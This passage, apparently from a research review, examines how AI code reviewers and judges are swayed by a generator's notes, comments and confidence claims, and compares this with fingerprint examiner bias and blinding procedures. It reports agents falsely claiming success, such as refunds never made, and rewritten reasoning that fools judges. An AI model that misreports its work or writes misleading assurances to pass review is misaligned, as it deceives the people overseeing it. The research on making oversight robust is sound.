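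The same distinction applies to a generator's notes. "All tests pass" accompanies nearly every fix, good or bad, so the main thing it can do is make a reviewer more lenient in general. A note like "The code looks for an earlier payment before charging, so no customer pays twice" gives a reason that holds only if the fix works. A reviewer that accepts such reasons without checking them misses errors in the cases where the generator was wrong.

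The models could often have caught the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked the chat model to check every claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So the main problem during the audits seems to have been that it didn't check the claims, much like the judges in the previous section that stopped investigating too early.

Getting the chat model to check the code for itself was harder than expected. Rewording each assurance as a claim "to verify" raised its detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On new functions, the rate rose from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Liu and Gao had picked this rewording because it did best of four strategies on the first sample, and they think that selection made it seem more effective than it was.

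They had more success when the model checked the claims in a separate call before the audit and was then shown which ones the code contradicted. In a test on 300 new pairs, with the hypothesis fixed beforehand, this raised the chat model's detection rate from 54% to 66% and did no harm when the notes were true. A second model, Qwen-Plus, gained 6 points, which was not significant. In an earlier comparison, removing the refuted claims without mentioning them helped less, as did having the model commit to a verdict before it saw the notes, which gained only about 5 points.

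### Comments in the code

An earlier verdict can also appear in the code itself, as a comment. For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs with one security flaw each. Eight models reviewed them without comments and with comments saying that a security review had approved the code. With the approval comments, detection rates changed by between −4 and +5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

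Thornton tested only 100 programs and ran each combination once, so the experiment could have missed a loss of a few points. A loss as large as the one the label "SAFE" caused in Llama 3.3 would have been obvious. Since every program had a flaw, the experiment also can't show whether the comments reduced false alarms.

The kind of flaw may explain part of the difference. Thornton's programs were mostly 15 to 60 lines long, and ordinary analysis tools could detect all the flaws. The five commercial models found at least 89% of them when the code had no comments. Shahriar and colleagues found that the gap in detections between the labels "VULNERABLE" and "SAFE" averaged 13 percentage points for flaws with a recognizable pattern and 20 for flaws that require reasoning about what the program does. The model also matters, as GPT-5.2 was in both experiments and reassurance had almost no effect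 on it in either.

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports the opposite result when the question is whether a program is correct. Comments that declared the code correct or cited an authority typically led judges to accept wrong programs. The double-payment fix is more like these programs than like Thornton's, because it contains no familiar security flaw and a reviewer has to think about several servers at once to see that it fails.

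## Experiments that withhold the author's account

The experiments in the last two sections added a made-up verdict or score to a review. Others remove real text, such as the generator's conversation or its statement that the work is finished, and measure what the reviewer then finds. These experiments test the kind of text that generators actually produce. But a generator's conversation also contains the task and the reasoning behind the work, so removing it changes several things at once.

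### Reviewing in a fresh session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the common advice to have work reviewed in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean and planted five errors in each. For example, one function for counting business days excluded Sundays but not Saturdays. The same model then reviewed every item three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. Song's October study also used these 30 items.

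The F1 score is the harmonic mean of *precision*, the share of a review's findings that match a planted error, and *recall*, the share of the planted errors that the review finds. If an item has five planted errors and a review reports four problems, two of which match, the review's precision is 50%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 44%.

| What the reviewer saw | F1, run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
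|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session: the work only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| New session: the work and the original request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Same session: the whole conversation | 25.7% | 28.6% | (19.4%, excluded) | 27.1% |
| Same session: the conversation and a first review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

The original paper, from March 2026, claimed that a new session given only the work beat all three alternatives, and that the ranking was the same in every run. Its significance tests used only the first run. When Song reused the data for his October paper, he found that the new session came first only in that run. He also excluded the unverifiable run of same-session reviews mentioned earlier. The new session's remaining lead over same-session review, 28.6% against 27.1%, is not significant (p = 0.26).

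If the doubtful run had been included, the lead would have been significant (p = 0.043), so the original conclusion depends on 30 reviews of uncertain origin. The new-session reviews also differed more from run to run than they did from the other reviews. Their F1 fell by 13.5 points between the first run and the third, nine times the remaining lead.

Even if the new-session reviewer's lead were reliable, it would be hard to attribute to the missing conversation, because that reviewer also didn't see the original request, which the same-session reviewer did. The condition that gave a new-session reviewer the request comes closer to removing the conversation alone, and its F1 was 3.3 points lower than in the same session. The scoring program may also have given too little credit to the many new-session reviews written in English, because it matched findings to planted errors by comparing keywords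 with Korean descriptions.

The reanalysis supported one result, that a second review in the same session did worse than a review in a new session (p = 0.004). The same-session condition is the most relevant to prior conclusions because the reviewer could see its own earlier verdict. However, the prompt for the second review asked the model to focus on parts it had not pointed out before. A model that followed this instruction would have left out some errors it had already found, which would lower its score even without anchoring.

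### Independence in four dimensions

Song distinguishes four ways a reviewer can be independent. It has *context independence* if it can't see the conversation that produced the work, and *temporal independence* if it reviews once, with no memory of earlier rounds. It has *structural independence* if it isn't subordinate to the generator, and *model independence* if it is a different model. Song treats *information restriction*, which also withholds the original request, as a separate setting that can be combined with any of these.

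Song's formal definition of context independence requires a reviewer's findings to depend on the work and not on the transcript of how the generator made it. A reviewer that opens NOTES.md, which summarizes that transcript, therefore lacks context independence even if it runs in a new session.

The October paper mainly studies model independence. In its best-known comparison, each piece of work received two reviews, and every reviewer saw only the work. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together matched 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude matched 64 (42.7%). The 95% interval for the gain is 6.7 to 22 percentage points.

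It is tempting to credit the difference between the models, but GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A single GPT-5.4 review matched 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. On the 29 items for which no review had failed, two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair matched 82, which is not a significant difference. (GPT-5.4 is also the reviewer that may have had the list of planted errors in its working directory.)

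The published figure comes from a favorable combination of runs. Claude's review matched 56 errors in the run used for the mixed pair, but 37 and 29 in the other two runs. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs matched between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, while pairs of Claude reviews matched between 30.0% and 42.7%.

The two models also tended to miss the same errors. One found 56 of 150 errors and the other found 64. If they had missed errors independently, they would together have found about 96, but they found 85. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 56.7% to 58.0%. Reviewers from other companies made their own kinds of mistakes. About 9% of their false alarms seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge, and most of these said that a real feature or tool did not exist.

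Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* that using a different model as the reviewer can make the final program worse. They used 116 recent programming-contest problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the writer's program, but no explanation from the writer, and had to return a final program without running anything. The table shows the share of final programs that passed the hidden tests.

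| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's programs and broke 13. It improved its own programs considerably, so a reviewer doesn't have to be a different model to help. After a review, the pass rate depended mostly on which model had reviewed the program and hardly on which had written it. No reviewer saw the writer's account, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of withholding it. But given how much the pass rate depended on the reviewer, we would learn little about blinding by comparing a blinded reviewer from one company with an exposed reviewer from another.

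### Taking the self-assessment out of a handoff

A more direct test comes with *cross-agent-review*, a public set of instructions for having one coding agent review another's work. Its central rule is to remove the implementer's self-assessment from what the reviewer receives. The test used six code changes, five with a planted bug and one without. Each had a redacted version and three in which the implementer expressed mild ("Tests pass."), moderate or strong confidence. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each reviewed every version twice, for a total of 96 reviews.

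| Version | Claude: bugs caught | Claude: rated critical | Claude: findings per buggy change | Claude: findings on the clean change | GPT-5.5: bugs caught | GPT-5.5: findings per buggy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted | 10 of 10 | 9 | 13.0 | 12.5 | 7 of 10 | 9.4 |
| Mild confidence | 10 of 10 | 6 | 9.7 | 11.5 | 8 of 10 | 2.6 |
| Moderate confidence | 10 of 10 | 7 | 12.0 | 9.5 | 7 of 10 | 2.4 |
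| Strong confidence | 10 of 10 | 7 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 10 of 10 | 4.0 |

Redaction didn't help either model catch more bugs, although the write-up concludes that the data support redaction. Claude caught all of the bugs in every version. GPT-5.5 caught 7 of 10 in the redacted version, no more than in any other version.

The write-up's main evidence is that Claude rated fewer bugs as critical when the implementer sounded confident, which the write-up calls a severity downgrade. But the experiment's answer key lists only one of the five bugs as critical, three as high and one as medium, so only two of the ten ratings in each version should have been "critical". Claude gave nine "critical" ratings in the redacted version and six or seven in the others, so the implementer's confidence moved its ratings closer to the key. The difference could also be chance, since a result at least this favorable to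 redaction would occur about 15% of the time if the versions had no effect.

The write-up is also wrong about the clean change. It says that Claude tolerates more false positives without redaction, but Claude reported about twice as many findings in the redacted version (12.5) as in the version with strong confidence (6.0). This change had no planted bug, so the findings are presumably false alarms, though nobody checked whether any were real problems.

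The same applies to GPT-5.5, which reported almost four times as many problems in the redacted version as in the mild one. The write-up treats most of the extra findings as real because few were nitpicks, but a reviewer can be wrong about a serious problem as easily as about a trivial one. GPT-5.5 did not catch more bugs, which suggests that it only became more willing to flag code.

The redaction may not have caused this change. The redacted version also included an instruction to take an adversarial stance, which could produce a long list of complaints on its own. Testing the effect of redaction would require removing the self-assessment and keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

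In the versions with strong confidence, the implementer's statements showed the reviewer where to look, a different flaw that the write-up acknowledges. For a bug that let users reach files outside a permitted folder, the implementer claimed to have "addressed the path traversal concern", the name for that type of bug. For an error at the boundary between pages of results, it claimed to have "walked through the boundary conditions". These hints may be why GPT-5.5 caught every bug in these versions. The statements resemble the false claim about custom conversion rules that Luo and colleagues' reviewer tested and refuted.

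The measurements are also rough. A program searched each review for keywords to decide whether the review had caught the bug, and by the write-up's estimate it was right 90% to 95% of the time. Each catch rate comes from ten reviews, two for each of five bugs, so a single grading mistake changes it by ten percentage points.

### The same work with a different account

Some experiments avoid these problems by keeping the work fixed and changing only what the agent says about it. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* reports the cleanest of these, a randomized test of agents' final messages that found no detectable increase in the acceptance of failed fixes. The upper limit of the 95% interval for that increase was 1.0, 1.7 or 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge.

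These limits give a rough ceiling for *f*, the share of correct rejections lost to exposure. GPT-6 Sol typically accepted 40% of an agent's failed fixes without any message and so rejected 60%. An increase of 3.5 points would therefore cancel about 6% of its correct rejections. For the other two judges, which rejected only about a third of the failed fixes, the same calculation gives 3% and 5%. Brown and colleagues' expert note had an *f* of 12% to 28%, so an ordinary closing message seems to do much less damage. (The ceiling is for the net effect, since some messages may also have exposed a failure.)

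The work itself is just as persuasive when the message is hidden. Judges that saw only the code accepted failed fixes by the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed fixes by the less capable half on the same tasks.

An agent's account can do much more harm when someone writes it to mislead. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the stated reasoning of web-browsing agents while leaving their actions and the screenshots unchanged. Invented claims of progress led two of the nine judges to accept failed runs 20 to 30 percentage points more often. Warning the judges not to trust the reasoning reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

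In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied false accounts that agents wrote themselves. In simulated customer service, an agent may say it has processed a refund when the database contains none. Five judges read about 200 conversations, some with a false success and some with a real one, either in full or without the agent's closing message. Advani measured the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5.

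Removing the closing message raised this figure for four of the five judges, by between 0.004 and 0.076, and lowered it by 0.022 for DeepSeek-R1. With so few conversations, differences of this size could be chance. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, went from 0.58 to 0.64, which is still poor. The judges could only read the conversation, so hiding a false claim about a refund didn't show them whether the refund was in the database. Removing all of the agent's text improved three judges and made two worse.

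A correct account may add little to a review. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) gave a verifier a question, the evidence, a proposed answer and, sometimes, the reasoning behind it. DeepSeek both answered and verified 400 questions that required combining several facts. Leaving out the original reasoning changed the accuracy of the final answers by at most one percentage point and the share of answers the verifier considered supported by at most three.

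When Zhang and Wu planted a factual error in the reasoning, the verifier changed its judgment of support in 34% to 55% of cases, mostly from supported to unsupported. With a prompt that didn't ask it to check the reasoning, it still changed its judgment in 10% to 22% of cases. Many of these changes were reasonable, because the verifier had noticed a real error in the text it was given, but the answer was often still right despite the error in the reasoning.

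On 100 of the questions, Zhang and Wu replaced the single verdict with separate verdicts on the answer and the reasoning. When a wrong name or date had been planted, the verifier judged 90% of the answers supported but only 12% of the reasoning faithful to the evidence. A reviewer of the double-payment fix could likewise give separate verdicts on whether the code works and whether NOTES.md describes it correctly. This would keep a bad note from counting against good code, but the experiment doesn't show that it would stop a convincing note from leading the reviewer to approve bad code.

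### Context that improves a review

Withholding earlier material can deprive the reviewer of useful information. Atlassian's *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* describes a reviewer that looks up similar past pull requests from the same repository and reads both the code changes and the review comments. In one case, an old change showed how the team preferred to write a type declaration, which the reviewer could not have inferred from the new code.

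In a trial on customers' pull requests in March 2026, developers changed their code in response to 31.9% of the reviewer's comments when it had no past code changes or comments to read, 36.9% when it had past code changes, and 41.9% when it also had past comments. But developers may follow a comment about local style more readily than one about a subtle bug, so the measure doesn't show that the reviewer caught more errors. The groups may also differ because the reviewer could get this history only if a similar past issue existed, and the post doesn't say whether the 7,777 comparison runs met the same condition.

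An earlier offline test compared the reviewer's comments with those of human reviewers. On 220 issues, the history raised precision from 5.9% to 8.3% and recall from 7.3% to 9.8%, but neither gain was significant. History from other repositories helped even less, because it referred to files and frameworks that the project didn't use.

More context doesn't always help, even when it comes from the right project. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) had eight models review 350 pull requests and counted how many of the human reviewers' objections they also raised. Given the changed lines and a short summary, the models raised between 15% and 31% of those objections. All eight did worse when Kumar added information about the surrounding code, and worse still with information about the tests. Kumar suspects that the extra text diluted the models' attention, but the longest prompts had only about 500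 tokens more than the shortest, so length alone probably doesn't explain the decline.

Which context the reviewer gets may matter more than how much. *LAURA* (2025) adds the pull request's title and description, more of the surrounding code, and examples of past reviews to the reviewer's prompt. Kumar cites an improvement of up to 38% in its main quality score. The description is the author's own account of the change, so this is evidence against hiding everything the author wrote, but it is weak because the gain comes from all the additions together.

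The original request is harder to classify, since it can bias a reviewer but also defines what the work should do. In Song's October data, withholding it changed GPT-5.4's overall F1 by only 0.2 points, but the effect differed greatly between types of work. On code, GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% with the request and 29.8% without it. On presentation scripts, it scored 15.4% with the request and 25.8% without. Song didn't test these differences for significance, but the result for code is plausible, because a reviewer that hasn't been told that no customer may pay twice has little chance of finding the flaw in the double-payment fix.

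This useful context contains no verdict on the work under review. Atlassian's reviewer reads objections to other changes, and the request predates the generator's work. A team can therefore keep such material and still withhold the generator's conclusions. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes a system at the company GA technologies that already partly separates the two kinds of information. Each reviewing agent starts without the conversation of the agent that launched it. One type of reviewer works from the source code alone, while another also gets a list of rules extracted from the company's past review comments and opens the ones that seem relevant.

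## Human evidence: fingerprint examiners who know the first examiner's conclusion

In fingerprint laboratories, one examiner decides that a crime-scene print came from a certain person, and a second examiner verifies the decision. In the FBI's laboratory, the second examiner used to learn of the identification before starting work. A government investigation has examined one famous error made under this arrangement, and researchers have run experiments on how such knowledge affects examiners.

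### Four experts and one wrong match

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and the FBI matched it to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. He was innocent but spent 14 days in custody. The US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), investigated the error and reported its findings in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

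According to the report's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint laboratory, marked features of the print so that a computer could search databases covering more than 47 million people. He decided that the fourth of 20 candidates from the criminal file was a match. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, viewed the prints on Green's screen and said the comparison looked good. Wieners then asked John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years of experience, to formally verify the match, and Massey confirmed it. After Mayfield's arrest, a court appointed an outside expert, Kenneth Moses, who also attributed the print to Mayfield. On the day Moses testified, the FBI learned that the Spanish police had traced the print to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud.

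Two other FBI examiners saw the prints informally and noticed differences, but neither completed a comparison. One of them may have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing. The Spanish police compared the print with Mayfield's after the FBI had named him, and reported in April that the result was negative. Two days later, without having asked the Spanish police for their reasons, the FBI replied that it was "absolutely confident".

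### How much the first conclusion mattered

A panel of seven fingerprint experts that the FBI convened soon after the error thought that knowing Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations. In its *Assessment of the Causes*, DOJ OIG was more cautious. It gave most weight to the unusual coincidence that as many as ten features of the print roughly fitted both men's fingers. It also blamed several errors of method, such as explaining away differences, but did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had contributed.

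That was partly because little evidence existed. Massey declined an interview and had left no record of his reasoning. Other witnesses described him as independent-minded, and he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding. Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his own review, but he was not a formal verifier.

DOJ OIG also pointed out that Moses had reached the same conclusion without any pressure from FBI colleagues. His error is therefore evidence against social pressure as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out anchoring, because he knew the FBI's conclusion. He recalled that when he saw eight matching features, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Nobody gave the two prints to a comparable expert who had never heard of the identification, so we can't tell from this case how much knowing the FBI's conclusion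 mattered.

Wieners also said that he had never had to resolve a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. DOJ OIG suggests that either the first examiners were very careful or verification was a weak check. The numbers fit both explanations. If one identification in 1,000 is wrong and verifiers catch half of the errors (both rates are invented), there is a 22% chance that verifiers reject none of 3,000 identifications.

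The evidence is much better for a different bias, which DOJ OIG calls *circular reasoning*. Green charted 15 features that the crime-scene print supposedly shared with Mayfield's. Five corresponded to nothing on Daoud's finger, and none of those five was among the seven features Green had marked before seeing Mayfield's print. DOJ OIG concluded that he had read them into blurred areas because Mayfield's print suggested them. A reviewer of the double-payment fix could make the same kind of mistake by reading the code with the generator's theory of the bug in mind, even if the note contained no verdict.

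### Experiments with examiners

Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) ran the experiment closest to ordinary verification, reported in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*. They gave 43 fingerprint specialists the same six comparisons. Sixteen received a worksheet that supposedly contained an internationally recognized expert's opinions in an actual case, and a copy of an official report. Twelve received conclusions that supposedly came from an ordinary competent examiner, and a control group of 15 saw only the prints. The researchers also assigned 86 medical students to the same three conditions.

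The specialists who saw an earlier conclusion became more reluctant to declare that two prints came from the same finger, rather than simply adopting that conclusion. They gave fewer definite answers and fewer wrong ones than the control group. The specialists made 4 errors and the students, who were about twice as numerous, made 46, so a student was nearly six times as likely to err on a given comparison.

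So knowing a prior conclusion can make a trained reviewer more careful. But a reviewer who declines to answer avoids some errors without detecting any, much like the AI reviewers that only became less willing to flag code. Four errors are too few to compare the groups of specialists closely, and other prints might have given a different result.

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, found that context could sway experts. Five examiners with an average of 17 years of experience had agreed to be tested at some point within the next year, but they didn't recognize the test when it came. A colleague gave each of them a pair of prints and said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. Each pair was actually one that the same examiner had declared a match in a criminal case about five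 years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the story, had confirmed that all five pairs matched.

The examiners were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. Three now called their pair a definite non-match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one kept the original verdict. With only five people, the 95% interval for the share who change their verdict runs from 28% to 99%. Dror and colleagues rightly argue that even one changed verdict in five would matter in criminal justice, but some examiners might have changed their minds after five years without any story, and the experiment had no control group to measure this. The story was also unusually strong, since it presented the match as a publicly admitted error rather than just one colleague's opinion.

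Experts in both experiments became less willing to declare a match, even though the results seem to conflict. Neither experiment shows an expert being persuaded to make a false identification, as may have happened to Massey. Examiners may find it easier to back away from an identification than to make one, since a false match can put an innocent person in prison. Similarly, on most datasets, claims of failure swayed Brown and colleagues' AI judges more than claims of success did.

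A computer's score can lead people to identify the wrong person. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a perpetrator's face with three candidates, all of them innocent. They thought a candidate looked more like the perpetrator if the software had supposedly given that candidate a higher similarity score, although the scores were random. In this task, 74% picked one of the innocent people, though some would presumably have done so without the scores.

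### Linear sequential unmasking

*Linear sequential unmasking* is a procedure for preventing circular reasoning by controlling when an examiner sees each piece of information. *Context Management Toolbox*, a letter published in 2015, proposed it for forensic comparisons. With fingerprints, it works as follows:

1. The examiner studies the crime-scene print without seeing the suspect's and records its features.
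2. The examiner states how confident they are in these judgments.
3. The examiner sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
4. The examiner may revise the first analysis only within set limits. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* adds that the examiner should document any changes.

The confidence ratings help others assess a later change. If an examiner was 55% sure of a blurred feature and drops it after seeing the suspect's print, there is little cause for concern, but dropping a feature they were 95% sure of calls for an explanation.

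In 2021, Dror and Kukucka published an expanded version that also covers the rest of the information in a case. Examiners should receive only what is relevant to their task, and still start with the evidence itself. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* orders the information by three criteria, with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant items first. For example, a forensic pathologist should examine the body before learning about the circumstances. *Biased and Biasing* applies the same idea to detectives, who should watch camera recordings before reading eyewitness testimony.

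If the examiner needs a colleague's verdict at all, these criteria would place it last, because it is highly biasing and less objective than the prints.

*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turns the expanded version into a worksheet for casework. The worksheet is also meant to let judges and juries see whether and how an analyst's opinion changed. In the Mayfield case, such a record would have shown that Green added at least eight of his 15 features after marking the print for the search.

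### Objections and practical problems

One objection is that the evidence of bias is limited. *A Biased Opinion* points out that many studies used only a few experts or relied on university students. This matters because students and specialists reacted differently to the same worksheets in Langenburg and colleagues' study. Experiments that demonstrate a bias also don't show that a particular order of work removes it.

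The extra work is another problem. In its *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses*, DOJ OIG recommended that examiners document their analysis of a crime-scene print before comparing it with a suspect's. But most computer searches don't lead to an identification, so documenting every print in full would waste a lot of work. DOJ OIG therefore suggested that examiners could first look briefly at the candidates. If one seemed close enough, they would put it aside and document the crime-scene print before continuing. This saves work, but by then the examiner has already seen the print that is supposed to stay hidden.

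Blind verification is hard to arrange if every case that reaches a verifier is an identification, because the verifier can infer the verdict from being asked. An FBI review team proposed including decoy prints in one verification per report. Up to 10% of these packages would contain difficult pairs that don't match. DOJ OIG objected that verifiers would recognize the blind test because it always came first. It preferred to mix non-matching pairs into a small share of all verifications, without letting the first examiner choose them. One of its consultants warned that convincing non-matches are rare.

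An alternative is an *evidence line-up*, in which the examiner picks the matching print from several, some of which are known not to match. In *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias*, line-ups neutralized the effect of background information on novices, and a second experiment supported using them only for verification. The results for novices don't establish whether line-ups would help experienced examiners.

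Withholding prior conclusions can also hide a useful warning. The Spanish police's negative result was a prior conclusion that the FBI should have taken seriously. The DOJ OIG recommended that in such disagreements the laboratory find out the other side's reasons and also assign new examiners to start over. It also advised against pressing a dissenting verifier to reach a consensus, because the first examiner might talk the verifier into agreeing.

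The FBI adopted some of these ideas. Five years later, DOJ OIG's *Review of the FBI's Progress Responding to the Recommendations* reported that examiners now documented the analysis and the comparison separately, and that the laboratory used blind verification in certain cases, including some that rested on a single identification.

### What carries over to AI reviewers

The human studies support the general concern that a competent reviewer can look at decisive evidence and still be influenced by someone else's conclusion. They don't provide a value of *f* for a coding agent. Their results conflict on whether exposure leads to more errors, and AI models differ a great deal from one another.

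A verifier at the FBI might have worried about contradicting a supervisor or about a formal dispute in which one colleague turned out to be wrong. These pressures have no direct counterpart in a model, which has no career to protect. But Wieners said he was swayed by respect for his colleagues' skill, and the AI judge that deferred to an expert's claim about the 200 customer records behaved in a similar way. That kind of deference would remain even without the social pressure.

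Models are much easier to test and blind than human examiners. Dror and colleagues needed old case files, advance consent and a five-year gap to get two verdicts on the same prints from the same person. A researcher can restart a model with no memory of its earlier review and run it hundreds of times with and without the earlier agent's note. The runs without the note also show how often the verdict changes by chance, which Dror's experiment couldn't measure. However, running one model 500 times is more like testing one examiner 500 times than testing 500 examiners, so the result may not hold for another model.

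When Daoud's prints arrived, Wieners quickly came to believe that they matched, but he kept his opinion to himself because he no longer trusted his own objectivity. He couldn't reset his own judgment, so he brought in another unit chief who had not worked on the identification. If an AI reviewer has seen an earlier conclusion, a team can restart the same model, provided that the new session can't find that conclusion in the files.

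## Reading order and restricted access: designs and how they were checked

Restarting a reviewer removes an earlier conclusion from its memory but not from the files it can read. Teams can address this in three ways, from weakest to strongest: asking the reviewer not to read the notes containing the conclusion, controlling the order in which it receives files (*sequencing*), and putting the notes where its tools can't reach them (*quarantine*).

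Asking a reviewer to leave certain files alone takes almost no effort, but in the experiments described above, warnings about prior conclusions helped on some tasks and not on others. Even a reviewer that follows the request may see a line of NOTES.md in the results when it searches for `charge_customer`.

Sequencing and quarantine work even if the reviewer ignores instructions. Sequencing requires a temporary quarantine, because the reviewer must not be able to access the notes until it has recorded its own verdict.

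### A procedure for sequencing

Linear sequential unmasking controls what a fingerprint examiner sees and when. A version for an AI reviewer could work like this:

1. **Freeze the work.** The team saves the work as a commit and reviews that commit. If the generator kept editing, the reviewer's two verdicts would be about different code.
2. **Export the permitted files.** A program copies the files on a list into an empty folder and starts the reviewer in a new container that holds only this folder.
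3. **Record a verdict.** The reviewer approves or rejects the work and gives its reasons, including the commands it ran and their output. The program stores this where the reviewer can't change it.
4. **Release the notes.** The program copies NOTES.md and the other withheld files into the container.
5. **Ask for a second verdict.** The reviewer states whether it has changed its mind and which piece of evidence was responsible.
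6. **Keep both verdicts.**

In the procedure above, the notes aren't in the container until step 4, after the program has stored the first verdict. An instruction to "derive the result first, then read the report", like the one in Dong's later prompts, isn't sequencing, because the report stays readable throughout.

The earlier calculation with Claude Sonnet 4.6's flip rates gives a rough estimate of how much it helps to keep the first verdict. Out of 1,000 fixes, a note claiming success turned 27 correct rejections and 60 wrong ones into approvals. A team that keeps both verdicts can identify these 87 fixes and have a person examine them, which it couldn't do with the final verdicts alone. If the person judges them all correctly, 810 of the 1,000 verdicts are right, compared with 750 for the blinded reviewer and 783 for the exposed one. The number of bad fixes that get through is 50, the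 same as with blinding and fewer than the 77 with exposure.

However, those flip rates come from reviews that contained the cue from the start. A reviewer that has just given a verdict may defend it, and would then flip less often for good and bad reasons alike. The team could get the second verdict from a new session, but that doubles the cost, and some verdicts would differ by chance.

In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents as coworkers in an organization, human reviewers agreed much more often after discussion than before it. Before any discussion, two reviewers reached the same verdict on 73.9% of the 157 runs that both had read. After discussion, they agreed on every check in 150 of those runs. The benchmark's AI judge matched a blind reviewer's verdict 82.0% of the time and the agreed verdict 94.7% of the time. Discussion may well have made the verdicts more accurate by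 correcting slips, but the later figures alone would greatly understate how much the reviewers had initially disagreed.

Some systems with several AI reviewers already have each reviewer write its own assessment before seeing the others'. *Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026) describes a system that generates comments on research papers. Each agent first writes up to three comments alone, to reduce conformity. The agents then evaluate one another's comments, and the system drops any comment that at least three of the five other agents oppose. The agent that wrote each remaining comment keeps, revises or withdraws it. *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System* (2026) has three agents review a paper separately, then shows them one another's reviews and lets them revise their own.

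### An export list for the double-payment fix

Step 2 is the hardest to get right. If the team deleted NOTES.md and gave the reviewer an ordinary checkout of the project, with all the files Git tracks and their history, the generator's conclusions would still be in several other places. The table lists invented examples of what the project might contain and what the team could do with each.

| Item | What it would tell the reviewer | Decision |
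|---|---|---|
| Specification and original bug report | No customer may pay twice for one order | Export |
| Source code | How the fix works | Export |
| Comment added with the fix: "safe on all servers" | The generator's verdict | Remove, and release it after the first verdict |
| Tests that existed before the fix | What the program already had to do | Export |
| New test `test_no_double_charge_on_any_server` | A claim in its name, though it uses only one server | Release after the first verdict |
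| NOTES.md | Steps to reproduce the bug, raw output, and "Root cause found, all tests pass" | Export the steps and the output, release the rest later |
| Generated page `test-report.html` | "142 passed, 0 failed" | Release later, since the reviewer can run the existing tests |
| Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md | Project rules, and perhaps a claim about the fix | Export the version from before the generator started |
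| Git history | The commit message "Fix double charges for good", and old versions of the notes | Don't export |

The history also has a legitimate use, because it lets the reviewer compare the code before and after the change. The team can provide this comparison without the history by exporting both versions. Git's `archive` command writes out the files of a single commit and leaves the history behind:

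```
git archive 4d5e6f spec src tests/existing | tar -x -C /review/after
git archive 1a2b3c spec src tests/existing | tar -x -C /review/before
```

Without the folder names, `git archive` would include every committed file, including NOTES.md. The command also leaves comments in the code. Removing all of them would be easy, but it could delete useful ones, such as an old comment explaining why the code retries a payment. It is better to remove only the comments that the generator added, which a program can find by comparing the two versions.

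A list of permitted files is safer than a list of forbidden ones because the mistakes are less harmful. A reviewer can ask for a file the team forgot to permit, but if the team forgets to forbid one, the reviewer may read a verdict and nobody will notice. Dong and Chen's answer key, for example, became public because an exclusion rule had the wrong path.

Splitting NOTES.md is harder. *Hearsay* found that models are bad at telling an earlier agent's claims from evidence, so a team shouldn't rely on a model to sort the lines afterwards. The team could have the generator write the steps for reproducing the bug in one file and its conclusions in another, and have a program copy the raw output directly from the command log.

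The new container also needs its own limits, since a reviewer with internet access could open the pull request and read its description.

### A shared container with separate conversations

Few published systems isolate a reviewer this thoroughly. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes instructions for itself, called skills, to get better at a type of task without seeing the official tests. A separate verifier writes substitute tests and runs them on the agent's output. The verifier starts in a fresh session without the agent's conversation or reasoning, to avoid confirmation bias.

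But the verifier works in the same container as the agent, because it needs the output files. Yan and colleagues state that separate sessions and prompts provide the isolation, not a filesystem sandbox, and that the verifier can see the files the agent wrote as output. If the agent wrote its conclusions in one of those files, the verifier could read them.

They protect the official tests much better, at four levels:

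- **Code:** the program gives the agent only the task and its environment files, and runs the verifier in a separate session.
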